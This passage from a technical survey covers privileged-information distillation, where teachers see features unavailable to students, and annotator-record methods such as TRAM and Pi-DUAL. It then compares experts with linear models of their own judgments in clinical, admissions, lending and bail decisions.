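| Student's training | Click model, 1 day of data | Purchase model, 30 days of data |
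|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0.6625 | 0.9040 |
| Teacher with privileged features only | 0.6637 | 0.8965 |
| Larger teacher without privileged features | 0.6704 | 0.9052 |
| Teacher with both kinds of feature | 0.6712 | 0.9084 |
| Larger teacher with both kinds of feature | 0.6745 | 0.9082 |

In live tests, distillation raised clicks by 5.0% and conversions by 2.3%. The click test used the larger teacher with both kinds of feature, so its gain can't be attributed entirely to the privileged features. In the offline comparison, a larger network alone improved results nearly as much as privileged features alone. The live purchase model's teacher was the same size as its student, so its gain is better evidence that the privileged features help.

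With equal-sized networks, the click student closed 29% of the AUC gap to its teacher, and the purchase student closed 5%. This fits the pattern in the synthetic experiments. The student can largely recover recent clicks in a category from the click history and item category it already has, but a visit that hasn't happened yet is much harder to predict.

The teacher with only privileged features did the most harm in the purchase task, although its AUC was 0.9651, far above any student's. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expensive items, which people look at for a long time but seldom buy. Suppose long visits end in a purchase 10% of the time overall, but only 3% of the time for expensive items. A teacher given only the length of the visit predicts 10% for expensive items too. The student is given the price, so it learns the teacher's overestimate for expensive items.

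More data can't remove the error introduced by a teacher that sees only the privileged features Z, but a lower λ can reduce it. With that teacher, the student's AUC fell from 0.9024 at λ = 0.1 to 0.8613 at λ = 0.9. With a teacher that saw both Z and the regular features X, it stayed between 0.9081 and 0.9084 over the same range. An ideal teacher that sees both predicts P(y|X, Z), which equals P(y|X) when averaged over Z given X, so its soft labels add no error that the student could learn. A teacher that sees only Z predicts P(y|Z), and its average at each X generally differs from P(y|X).

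Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank*, found similar failures on public search data. They gave the teacher the features most correlated with the label and withheld them from the student. They scored the rankings with NDCG@8, which rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first eight results. For every method, they reported the score from the training epoch that did best on the test set, which inflates all the scores.

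| Student's training | Yahoo | Istella | Web30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0.517 | 0.402 | 0.241 |
| Teacher with the student's own features | 0.522 | 0.402 | 0.241 |
| Teacher with privileged features only | 0.557 | 0.380 | 0.205 |
| Teacher with both kinds of feature | 0.566 | 0.417 | 0.252 |

The second row is a useful control, because it shows that distillation without privileged features achieved almost nothing here.

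### Why unlabeled data helps

Yang and colleagues explain the gains with a linear model in which the label is

y = ⟨w, x⟩ + ⟨v, z⟩ + noise.

The privileged features z are completely independent of x, so the student can't predict any part of them. With n labeled examples and d student features, plain regression has an expected error, beyond that of the best rule on X, of

d(σ² + ‖v‖²)/(n − d − 1).

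Here σ² is the variance of the noise and ‖v‖² is the variance that z adds to the label. The finite-data formula is the same as for a student trained on noisy labels, because z acts as noise for a student that cannot see it.

Now a teacher learns from both x and z, and then supplies soft labels for m further examples that have features but no labels. Leaving out a small remainder, the error of a student trained on all n + m soft labels is

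dσ²/(n − d − k − 1) + d‖v‖²/(n + m − d − 1),

where k is the number of privileged features. The teacher can separate the effect of z from that of x, so only σ² disturbs its estimate of w. The soft labels still vary with z, but this variation averages out over n + m examples instead of n.

Without unlabeled examples, the benefit disappears in this model. The residuals of the teacher's regression are uncorrelated with x on the training examples, so replacing the labels with the teacher's predictions doesn't change the student's weights. The failure on the 300 CIFAR-10 images is consistent with this, though those models weren't linear.

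Most search and shopping sessions end without the event of interest, so their logs contain many suitable examples. In the public data sets, 2% to 9% of queries had any positive result. Yang and colleagues treated the rest as unlabeled and found that the advantage of privileged features grew as positive labels became scarcer.

### When a better teacher doesn't make a better student

The same team trained models on Amazon's search logs to rank products by how likely the user was to buy them. They tried three privileged features and scored each model relative to a student with no teacher.

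| Privileged feature | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the product on the page | 1.182 | 1.078 |
| Whether the user clicked | 2.121 | 1.082 |
| Whether the user added it to the cart | 2.292 | 1.073 |

The teacher that saw add-to-cart data performed best, but its student was the worst of the three, although it still beat the baseline. The students differed only slightly, and the results have no error margins. Averaging the losses from all three teachers did better, at 1.112. A simpler alternative, training the student to predict clicks first and then purchases, reached 1.077 without a teacher.

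In a controlled experiment on the public data, Yang and colleagues generated an artificial privileged feature and made it progressively more similar to the label, until the two were identical. The student first improved and then got worse. They argue that it got worse because a feature this predictive also accounts for the random noise in the label. The teacher's soft labels then reproduce the noise instead of removing it, which makes the student's estimates more variable.

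Their second theorem shows another way extra features can hurt. The teacher may receive only some of the hidden features that affect the label, and each one it receives adds a weight to estimate from the n labeled examples. In one example, the student has 10 features, 50 labeled examples and 950 unlabeled ones, and the noise variance (225) and ten hidden weights (10 down to 1, in steps of 1) come from their simulation.

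| Hidden features the teacher receives | Variance it can't explain | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 610 | 156 |
| 5 | 280 | 86 |
| 8 | 230 | 78 |
| 10 | 225 | 81 |

The last two features explain only 5 of the 610 units of variance, too little to offset the error added by estimating their weights. But this doesn't fully explain the experiment with a single artificial feature. In the theorem's formula, making a single feature explain more of the label always lowers the student's error, because the number of weights stays the same. The theorem also assumes that the privileged features are independent of the noise, whereas the artificial feature came to match it.

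### Later purchases and earlier mammograms

Recent work has tried to focus distillation on what the student can learn. *Learning from the Future* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the next item a user will choose, using a teacher that also sees what the user chose after that item. The teacher and student are the same network, which can attend to later items only when it acts as the teacher. On Amazon video-game reviews and Yelp business reviews, the student kept about half of the teacher's gain.

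They also skip the soft labels where the teacher and student disagree most. On the video-game data, leaving out the top fifth in each batch raised the share of cases with the right item in the top 20 by about 7% compared with using every label, but on Yelp it made little difference. Large disagreement can mean that the soft label depends on the future, or that the student hasn't yet learned a pattern in the past. The method can't distinguish the two, though it lets examples back in once the disagreement shrinks. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of language models that learn from copies of themselves, likewise considers privileged information safe when the student can reconstruct it from its own input.

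*HME-PFD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, used records of how long users stayed on an advertiser's page, which were missing for many training examples. During training, its student has several output branches that imitate the teacher, and the privileged features determine which branch handles each example. A separate output makes the predictions. This method lowered the prediction loss by up to 0.09% in one task and 0.42% in another compared with no distillation. The best version lowered the loss by only 0.04% compared with ordinary privileged features distillation, and two versions were slightly worse.

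Branches chosen by the privileged features can provably match the teacher more closely than a single branch can. But closer imitation doesn't guarantee better predictions of the true label, because the extra closeness can come entirely from evidence that is unavailable when the student is used.

In medicine, the privileged evidence is often a test that most patients won't have. *OC-Distill* (2026) trains a model to predict risks in intensive care from vital signs, using a teacher that also has clinical notes. *Pathway-Structured Privileged Distillation for Deployable Computational Pathology* (2026) uses a teacher with RNA measurements and a student with only tissue images. It warns that many methods force the two models' internal features to match, as if everything in the RNA were visible in the images.

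In *Single-Exam Mammography Risk Prediction with Privileged History Distillation*, Karimian, Belharbi and colleagues (2026) predict breast cancer from a woman's current mammogram and use her earlier ones only in training. The student learns to estimate a numerical summary of each earlier examination from the current one, much as in Vapnik and Izmailov's knowledge transfer. It also trains on the actual outcomes and on soft labels from teachers that have the full history.

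On a Swedish data set, distillation raised the AUC for predicting cancer within five years from 0.829 to between 0.853 and 0.855, depending on the type of network. Models that used the earlier mammograms when making predictions reached 0.851. Predictions one to three years ahead did not improve, but removing the history had barely reduced their performance. Two other data sets, from the United States and Britain, also showed significant gains at five years.

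If a student with one mammogram can match a model with several, most of the useful information in the earlier mammograms must be recoverable from the current one. A model trained only on outcomes could in principle learn to recover it too, but only 533 of the 8,723 women in the Swedish data later developed cancer. The earlier mammograms probably help in the same way as the relevant features in the synthetic experiment, by making up for a shortage of labels.

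## Annotator records as extra features, and a retest of the transfer claims

Besides evidence about the patient, such as an earlier mammogram, extra evidence can include who labeled the example, how quickly they answered and how many labels they had given before. A new example has no such annotator record because nobody has labeled it, so the finished model can't use one. But the record may help during training by showing which labels to distrust.

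### One extractor, two heads

In *Transfer and Marginalize* (2022), Collier, Jenatton and colleagues built a neural network called TRAM around this idea. Its feature extractor, φ, converts the student input x into a list of numbers, the features. One output head, g, predicts the label from these features and the annotator record a. A second head, h, predicts the same label from the features alone.

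For an example with label L, the training loss is

ℓ(L, g(φ(x), a)) + ℓ(L, h(stop[φ(x)])),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy. Training normally adjusts every weight that contributed to a loss, following the gradient, which gives the direction of change that reduces the loss fastest. The "stop" passes the features forward to h but blocks the gradient on the way back. The first term therefore adjusts g and φ, while the second adjusts only h. After training, the user discards g and the records and keeps φ and h, which together cost no more to run than an ordinary network.

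Suppose a careless labeler picks at random among ten classes and labels a picture of a ship as a frog. An ordinary network can reduce its loss on this example only by changing how it processes the picture. In TRAM, g can learn that this labeler picks each class 10% of the time, whatever the picture shows. It then ignores the features on this labeler's examples, so those examples stop influencing φ. If the record is detailed enough to single out one example, g can also memorize the wrong label from the record alone. Either way, φ learns mostly from the correct labels.

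The deployed head h still trains on the wrong labels. In the basic version, h is a single layer with little capacity to memorize individual examples, so random errors largely average out. With enough data, h approaches the average label at each x, as the student does in the reversed setting. TRAM therefore doesn't remove learnable error, but its better features help h approach that average with limited data.

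Collier and colleagues first tested this on 2,500 simulated points from a sine curve, with about 30% of the labels replaced by random numbers. They trained one feature extractor with a record of which labels were random and another without it, froze both, and fitted a linear model to each set of features. The linear model fitted the average label at each point almost perfectly when it used the features learned with the record, and much worse when it used the others. In a similar classification task, the model trained with the record agreed with the ideal classifier 96.7% of the time, compared with 91.0% for the model trained without it.

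### Results with human and simulated annotators

Collier and colleagues' first test with real annotators used CIFAR-10H, for which online workers relabeled 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. For each label, the dataset records the worker's identity, reaction time and number of previous labels. They kept 16,400 labels from 82 workers and deliberately included the 41 least accurate, so only about 79% of the labels were correct.

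A larger test used 16 existing image classifiers to relabel ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A seventeenth "annotator" gave random labels to about 10% of the images. The record for each label contained the classifier's identity and the probability it had assigned to that label. About 68% of the new labels matched the originals.

| Training method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10H | Accuracy, relabeled ImageNet |
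|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 67.0% | 71.7% |
| TRAM | 70.1% | 72.5% |
| Distillation, teacher without the record | 70.1% | 72.6% |
| Distillation, teacher with the record | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| TRAM with soft labels from a teacher with the record | 71.8% | 73.8% |

TRAM beat the plain model on both data sets, but so did ordinary distillation, which used no annotator records. Giving the distillation teacher those records added only 0.1 points, so nearly all of that method's gain came from distillation itself. Combining TRAM with distillation worked best.

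TRAM's gain depended on how informative the record was and how large the network was. Without the classifiers' probabilities, TRAM's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 72.0%. With a network a quarter of the size, TRAM scored 62.4% and the plain model 62.1%, a difference within the normal variation between runs. A small network can't memorize many wrong labels, so TRAM has less damage to prevent.

### Which records help

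Neural networks tend to learn correct labels first, because these follow patterns that many examples share, and to memorize wrong labels later. Stopping training early is therefore a good defence against wrong labels. Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, measured the effect of early stopping on a harder version of CIFAR-10H, in which they gave each image a wrong label if any worker had chosen one. Only 35.4% of the labels were correct. A plain model scored 55.0% with early stopping and 42.6% without it, while TRAM scored 64.9% with it and 59.2% without it.

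They ran the same comparison on three other data sets. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N also have human labels, and about 60% of the labels in the versions they used are correct. The records for these two data sets give only averages over batches of images. ImageNet-PI, which the team created, has labels from 16 classifiers, with added randomness that left 16.2% of the labels correct. Its records list each classifier's size, its accuracy on clean test data and its confidence in the label it gave.

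To test what makes a record useful, they also trained TRAM with three artificial records. The first only flags whether the label is wrong. The second is the label itself. The third flags whether the label is wrong and, if it is, includes the label. All accuracies below are with early stopping.

| Data set | Plain model | TRAM, real record | TRAM, error flag | TRAM, label itself | TRAM, flag plus wrong label |
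|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 55.0% | 64.9% | 63.3% | 38.3% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10N | 80.6% | 80.5% | 87.9% | 48.9% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100N | 60.4% | 59.7% | 62.4% | 34.9% | 67.4% |
| ImageNet-PI | 47.7% | 53.3% | 53.6% | 41.0% | 56.5% |

The real records helped on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-PI, where they describe individual labels, but not on the other two data sets, where they are batch averages.

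Using the label itself as the record greatly hurt performance. The head g can copy the label from the record without using the features, so φ learns almost nothing from the images and the deployed head gets poor features. A record can therefore be too informative, and adding every available piece of metadata is risky without checking how well each piece predicts the label.

The error flag marks exactly which labels are wrong, but it did no better than the real record on CIFAR-10H. Without early stopping, it did much worse, at 46.5% against 59.2%. The flag doesn't show which wrong label the worker gave, so g still needs the image to memorize that label. The real record varies much more between examples, so g can more easily memorize wrong labels from the record alone.

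The third artificial record contains all the information g needs to fit the wrong labels and none about the correct ones. It produced the best results in the table, but building it requires knowing which labels are wrong. On a version of ImageNet-PI with 51.9% correct labels, however, TRAM scored 66.8% with this record, below both the plain model (68.3%) and TRAM with the real record (69.7%). When 95.1% of the CIFAR-10H labels were correct, TRAM with the real record scored 85.1%, below the plain model's 85.8%.

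Distillation again gained little from the records. Across the four data sets in the table, students whose teacher had the real record were between 2.5 points less accurate and 0.8 points more accurate than students whose teacher didn't have it.

Enlarging TRAM's extractor beyond a certain size hurt accuracy on CIFAR-10H because the extractor could memorize wrong labels from the images. Enlarging the part of g that processes the record helped because more of the memorizing then happened there.

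Since a useful record mainly has to be easy to memorize, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added a random identifier to each example. This version of TRAM, called TRAM++, raised accuracy from 64.9% to 66.8% on CIFAR-10H and from 80.5% to 83.9% on CIFAR-10N. They also tuned more settings for TRAM++ than for TRAM, so the identifiers may not account for the whole improvement. Still, the result suggests that a method can benefit from extra training inputs that contain no information about the labeler or the image. Random hints had likewise worked as well as real ones in tests of SVM+.

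### The retest

An improvement over a plain model is therefore weak evidence that a student has learned anything from the privileged information. This is the central point of a 2025 critique by Provodin and colleagues in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They argue that existing theory gives little reason to expect privileged information to help in any particular case. They also repeated earlier experiments on generalized distillation and TRAM, and attributed many of the apparent gains to peculiarities of the data or changes in the model's design.

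Generalized distillation had looked strongest in simulations with 200 training examples. Provodin and colleagues increased the number, and by 2,000 examples all the models had an accuracy of 0.95. This confines the benefit to very small data sets, at least in this simulation, but doesn't by itself refute the original claim that a good teacher speeds up learning.

The result on handwritten digits is more damaging, because distillation's advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the models for longer. The plain student reached the same accuracy without the teacher, so the original experiment had measured it before it finished learning.

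In an experiment on synthetic data, TRAM did just as well when every annotator record was replaced with zeros. Zeros carry no information, but g still had its own layers and h still couldn't influence the extractor, so the benefit in that experiment must have come from the design.

The ImageNet-PI study suggests that TRAM's design explains only part of its results on human labels. TRAM's accuracy on CIFAR-10H ranged from 38.3% to 67.8% depending on the record, so the content of the record mattered. On CIFAR-10N, the same design with an uninformative record did no better than a plain model. Provodin and colleagues didn't rerun CIFAR-10H or ImageNet. Running TRAM on CIFAR-10H with zeros in place of the records would show how much of its 9.9-point gain comes from the records.

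Finally, Provodin and colleagues compared the methods on four real data sets, and neither distillation nor TRAM beat a plain model on any of them. The clearest example is Repeat Buyers, a data set from online shopping:

| Model | Score on Repeat Buyers |
|---|---|
| Teacher, which has the privileged features in use | 73.2 |
| Plain model | 63.1 |
| Generalized distillation | 62.9 |
| TRAM | 62.9 |

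The privileged features improved a model that could use them by about 10 points but did not help the students. We would expect this if the ordinary features carry little information about the privileged ones, as with the purchase model at Taobao.

None of the four data sets includes annotator records. They test whether a student can benefit from hidden facts about an example, not whether annotator records can help training discount wrong labels. Collier and colleagues did report a small gain from such facts. They trained TRAM to recognize toxic comments on news sites, using the identity groups mentioned in each comment as the hint, and accuracy rose from 97.8% to 98.2%. A simpler model that trained with the hints and received zeros in their place at test time also scored 98.2%.

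### Evidence since the retest

Later experiments support the criticism of plain distillation. In *Privileged learning via a multi-task distilled approach*, Martínez-García, Vadillo and colleagues (2026) tested distillation on eight tabular datasets, hiding the feature most correlated with the label in each. On six of them, it recovered less than 7% of the gap between a plain model and a teacher that had the hidden feature. On the other two it recovered 17% and 60%, but those gaps were only about half a percentage point.

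The same team did much better on satellite images by training the student to predict the hidden evidence. The task was to tell highways from rivers in ordinary colour images, with a near-infrared image as the hint. The plain model had an error rate of 12.0%, compared with 3.9% for a model that also received the infrared image at test time. Distillation reached only 11.5%. A student that first predicted the infrared image from the colour one, then used that prediction to classify the scene, reached 6.0%. Training both steps together with soft labels lowered the error rate to 4.8%, which closes 89% of the gap between the first two models.

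One likely reason is the amount of information in the hint. A soft label for a two-class task adds one number per image, while the infrared image adds 4,096 pixel values. But unlike the plain model, the successful students also had a network for predicting the infrared image, so Provodin and colleagues' objection about model design applies here too. Training the larger network without the infrared images would show how much the extra size contributed.

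A gain for the teacher doesn't guarantee one for the student. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) treats the two separately. It defines the potential of the extra evidence as the difference in error between an idealized learner that never has it and one that has it even when in use. Realization is how much of that potential a student keeps after losing the evidence. On Repeat Buyers, the potential was large and the realization was zero.

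Bokov and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the potential from training data before choosing a method. In two kinds of experiment, the estimate tracked the actual gains as the quality of the extra evidence varied. But they say there is still no general explanation of how and when privileged information transfers.

Other recent results are mixed. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) argues that information about how training data was generated can speed up and improve the training of general-purpose models for tables. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) found that showing a strong teacher language model the solutions lowered its student's average score from 53.6% to 51.2%.

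### Separating the labeler's errors from the answer

The most direct counter-evidence on annotator records comes from *Pi-DUAL* (Wang, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, 2023), a successor to TRAM that Provodin and colleagues didn't test. Wang and colleagues agreed that earlier methods using such records didn't consistently beat plain models. They blamed the training target, because TRAM's deployed head learns to predict the labels people gave, including their mistakes, rather than the correct answers.

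Pi-DUAL uses three networks. A prediction network f sees only the student input, a noise network ε sees only the record, and a gate γ, also computed from the record, decides how much to rely on each. During training, the combined output

(1 − γ(a)) f(x) + γ(a) ε(a)

has to match the given label. In use, only f remains. Because the noise network can account for a wrong label, f can give the correct answer without any penalty. Like TRAM++, Pi-DUAL also adds a random identifier to each record.

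Wang and colleagues report that Pi-DUAL beat the best previous methods by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10H and 6.8 points on the noisier version of ImageNet-PI. With weak records, it only matched earlier methods. Wrong labels can also be handled without records. On the CIFAR-10N task from the table above, *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) reached 95.78% by estimating the reliability of the given labels and of the model's proposed replacements. This is well above the 89.3% that TRAM reached there with the artificial record of every error, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the network and training procedure differ.

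Pi-DUAL assumes that mistakes depend only on the record. Suppose a lazy labeler is given a random 60% of the pictures and labels them all "frog", while careful people label the rest correctly. In the reversed setting, the student isn't told who labeled each picture. At least 60% of the labels for every kind of picture are "frog", so the student learns to answer "frog" every time. TRAM's deployed head has the same problem, however good its features are, because it trains on the same mixture of labels. Pi-DUAL can learn that this labeler's identity alone predicts the answer "frog", and then train f on the careful labels.

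If the lazy labeler instead chooses at random among ten classes, ships get the label "ship" 46% of the time and each wrong label 6% of the time. These errors average out in the reversed setting, but the records can still reduce the number of examples the student needs.

Training with records requires a log of what caused the errors. The log must be detailed enough to separate bad labels from good ones, but it must not reveal the good labels. The reversed setting needs no such log, but the errors must be unpredictable from the student input. Neither approach can correct a mistake that every labeler makes, such as rating all dense breasts too high.

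## Clinicians, admissions committees and bail judges compared with models of their decisions

Psychologists compared experts with models of the experts' decisions decades before Vapnik proposed privileged information. They asked an expert to judge a set of cases, fitted a simple formula to the judgments, and checked whether the expert or the formula predicted the outcomes better. The formula was often more accurate, even though it was fitted only to the expert's judgments and not to the outcomes. Psychologists call this bootstrapping, which has a different meaning in statistics. The expert is the teacher, the formula is the student, and the recorded facts about each case, called cues, are the student's input.

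### The lens model equation

These studies measure accuracy by validity, the correlation between predictions and outcomes. The lens model equation, which Tucker put into its usual form in 1964, shows where an expert's validity comes from. It starts with two linear regressions on the same cues, one predicting the expert's judgments and the other predicting the outcomes. Each leaves a residual, the part that the weighted sum of cues doesn't explain. These residuals are uncorrelated with the cues, and so with both linear predictions. The expert's validity therefore has only two sources, the match between the linear predictions and the match between the residuals:

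expert's validity = G·Rs·Re + C·√(1 − Rs²)·√(1 − Re²)

- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and their linear prediction, so it measures how predictable the outcomes are from the cues.
- Rs is the same correlation for the expert's judgments, and measures how consistently the expert follows a linear rule.
- G is the correlation between the two linear predictions. It is 1 if the expert's implicit weights match the right ones.
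- C is the correlation between the two residuals.

The model of the expert is the first regression without its residual, so

model's validity = G·Re.

Suppose G = 0.9, Re = 0.6 and Rs = 0.8. The model's validity is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If C is 0, the expert's validity is 0.8 times as high, or 0.43. Otherwise the residuals add C × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48C, so the expert draws level at C = 0.225 and wins above that. In general, the expert wins when

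C > G·Re·√((1 − Rs)/(1 + Rs)) / √(1 − Re²).

The threshold falls as the expert becomes more consistent. With the same G and Re, the required C drops from 0.39 at an Rs of 0.5 to 0.11 at an Rs of 0.95.

C shows whether the part of the judgments that the model can't capture is signal or error. C is near 0 if that part comes from fatigue or a misleading first impression, and positive if it comes from useful extra evidence. But a positive C doesn't prove that the expert had extra evidence, because C is also positive if the expert combines the cues in a valid nonlinear way, for example by treating one high test score as alarming only when another is low.

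A G below 1 reflects learnable error, because the model copies the expert's wrong weights. However, correlation ignores constant errors, so an expert who rates every patient too high by the same amount has the same validity as one who doesn't. The earlier criterion for when withholding Z helps includes these errors because it uses squared error.

### Clinicians who saw the same scores as the model

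In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) applied the equation to 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, based on the patients' 11 scores from a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Goldberg compared these ratings with the patients' diagnoses of psychosis or neurosis. He then fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings, using the same 11 scores.

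| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of the ratings | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Validity of the model | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| G | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Re | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rs | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| C needed for the ratings to win | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The last row follows from the formula above. The typical psychologist fell short of the threshold, and 86% of the models outperformed the psychologist they were modeling. When Goldberg fitted each model to a tenth of the patients' profiles and tested it on the remaining patients, the models outperformed the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

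The psychologists saw the same profile as the model, so there was no extra evidence to withhold. The model could remove only inconsistency and nonlinear judgment. Many clinicians believed that these profiles had to be read as patterns, with the meaning of one score depending on the others. The positive C suggests they were partly right, but they lost more accuracy by applying the method unevenly than they gained from using it.

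Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists removed much of their inconsistency without a model. The average kept the nonlinear judgment they shared, and this contained enough signal for the average to be slightly more accurate than a model of it. So when many teachers rate each example, there may be little noise left for a student to average out.

Neither method corrected the psychologists' weights. A model of the typical psychologist had a validity of 0.31, which was 0.03 higher than the psychologist's own because the model was more consistent. A regression on the actual diagnoses had a validity of 0.46. The model fell 0.15 short of that because it had copied the psychologist's weights. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that a model of judges who share a misconception will reproduce it.

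### An admissions committee and random weights

Admissions committees often know more about an applicant than a model does. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* describes a test at the University of Oregon's psychology department, where faculty members rated 111 graduate students from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). A linear model of the admissions committee's ratings used each student's Graduate Record Examination score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college. It did not use the letters of recommendation that were also in applicants' files. The committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty ratings, and the model's had a correlation of 0.25.

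This is weak evidence that the committee's extra material did harm. The committee's rating scale changed from year to year, so Dawes could measure the validity of its ratings on only 23 of the students. A correlation from 23 people has a standard error of about 0.2, far more than the difference between the two figures. The comparison also leaves out everyone the committee rejected. If applicants with poor grades got in only when their letters were excellent, grades and letters would offset each other among the admitted students, and both the cues and the committee would look less useful than they were.

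Dawes also asked whether the models succeeded because they captured the experts' knowledge. He and Corrigan had built 10,000 models for each of five tasks. They drew the weights at random and fixed only the direction of each cue, so higher grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes |
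|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses under an artificial rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better on every task. Like the random hints that matched real ones in SVM+, this control shows that a student can beat its teacher without having learned much from it. The experts mainly contributed the choice of cues and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Equal weights also beat regression fitted to the true outcomes in three of the four tasks that allow the comparison, because the samples were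 too small to estimate the weights accurately.

Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease separates these two kinds of expertise. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded features of each and then rated the overall severity of the disease. According to Dawes, the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the recorded features did predict survival. A model of the overall ratings would have learned almost nothing useful. The doctors' expertise was in the features they recorded, which became part of X.

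The form of the model can also change the result. Libby gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked which firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time and linear models of their judgments 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. Goldberg pointed out that many of the ratios had very skewed distributions. After he rescaled them and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat the officers. Part of the officers' apparent advantage had come from using the same ratios in a way that the first models couldn't represent.

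### Bail judges and the missing outcomes

Judges deciding on bail see the defendant in person and hear arguments from lawyers, while a model has only recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. In a 2018 study, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges in New York City with two kinds of model, one trained on outcomes, mainly whether released defendants appeared in court, and one trained to predict the judges' decisions. *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports that the model that predicted the judges' decisions did better than the judges at reducing crime, which here includes failing to appear.

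Such comparisons are missing some outcomes, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Researchers could assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded facts, but that ignores everything else the judge saw. If a gang tattoo signals a real risk and judges jail defendants who have one, this assumption makes those defendants look safer than they are, so any rule that ignores tattoos appears better than it is.

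Kleinberg and colleagues used the court's random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of 100. Random assignment makes the two judges' defendants alike on average. A model can select for jail the 20 riskiest of the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released. The other 70 were released, so their outcomes are known, and researchers can compare them with the 70 whom the strict judge released. Researchers can test a model of the judges in the same way, by having it select from the same 90 the 20 defendants whom judges in general would be most likely to jail.

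This kind of comparison is impossible for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the team simulated their results under several assumptions about how much the judges' private information mattered. The team also chose to study bail decisions partly because the law in this setting allows judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. In sentencing, a judge may also want to punish or deter, so a decision that looks like a poor prediction could reflect a different goal.

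The model trained on outcomes could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%. Its predictions also showed that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk defendants charged with something minor, and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. This error can be predicted from the records, so we would expect a model of the judges to copy it.

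The model of the judges still outperformed them, which implies that the judges' departures from their own usual pattern contained more error than useful information. Some departures come from the defendant's demeanour or other evidence missing from the records, and some from fatigue or mood. A model fitted to many judges also averages out their individual habits, much as Goldberg's average of 29 psychologists did. We therefore can't tell from this result how much of the gain came from removing the judges' extra evidence.

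Later work on the same data suggests the problem isn't uniform. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing the judges' decisions with a model's where those errors occurred improved the results, but whether to replace all decisions depended on how policymakers weighed jailing against misconduct. In a different setting, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges deciding alone made fewer classification errors than a nine-factor risk score would have.

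### How general the effect is

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined mathematical analysis with data from earlier studies and concluded that a model of the judge improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He therefore thought people could use the method even without outcomes to check it against.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, later analyzed 259 tasks from 78 papers. The average validity was 0.64 for the models and 0.55 for the people. C averaged only 0.05, but it was higher when people had a chance to use information of their own. It averaged 0.13 on tasks where judges had to find or infer the cues themselves and 0.03 where experimenters supplied them. It was also higher for experts (0.17) than for novices (0.03). The models' advantage was smaller in both high-C groups, although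 they still had higher average validity in every category examined. The differences in C may be somewhat exaggerated, because Karelaia and Hogarth assumed that C was 0 in the many experiments that didn't report it.

The advantage is much smaller for experts in natural settings. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, collected 52 tasks that resembled real decisions and left out those in which people received feedback. They subtracted each judge's validity from the model's:

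| Field | Number of tasks | Model's advantage, all judges | Model's advantage, experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Business | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Education | 6 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Psychology | 9 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Other | 13 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| All | 52 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the benefit depends on the field, and most of the confidence intervals for individual fields include zero. The high average in psychology depends heavily on one study, in which eight students judged other students' attitudes and the models' advantages were 0.73 and 0.67. In 10 of the 52 tasks, the model was no better than the judges. For example, when clinicians estimated people's intelligence from Rorschach inkblot tests, the models' validity was 0.14 to 0.17 lower than the clinicians'. Correcting for measurement error in a subset of the tasks raised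 the overall advantage to 0.23 and made it larger for experts than for novices, so the difference between the two groups is also uncertain.

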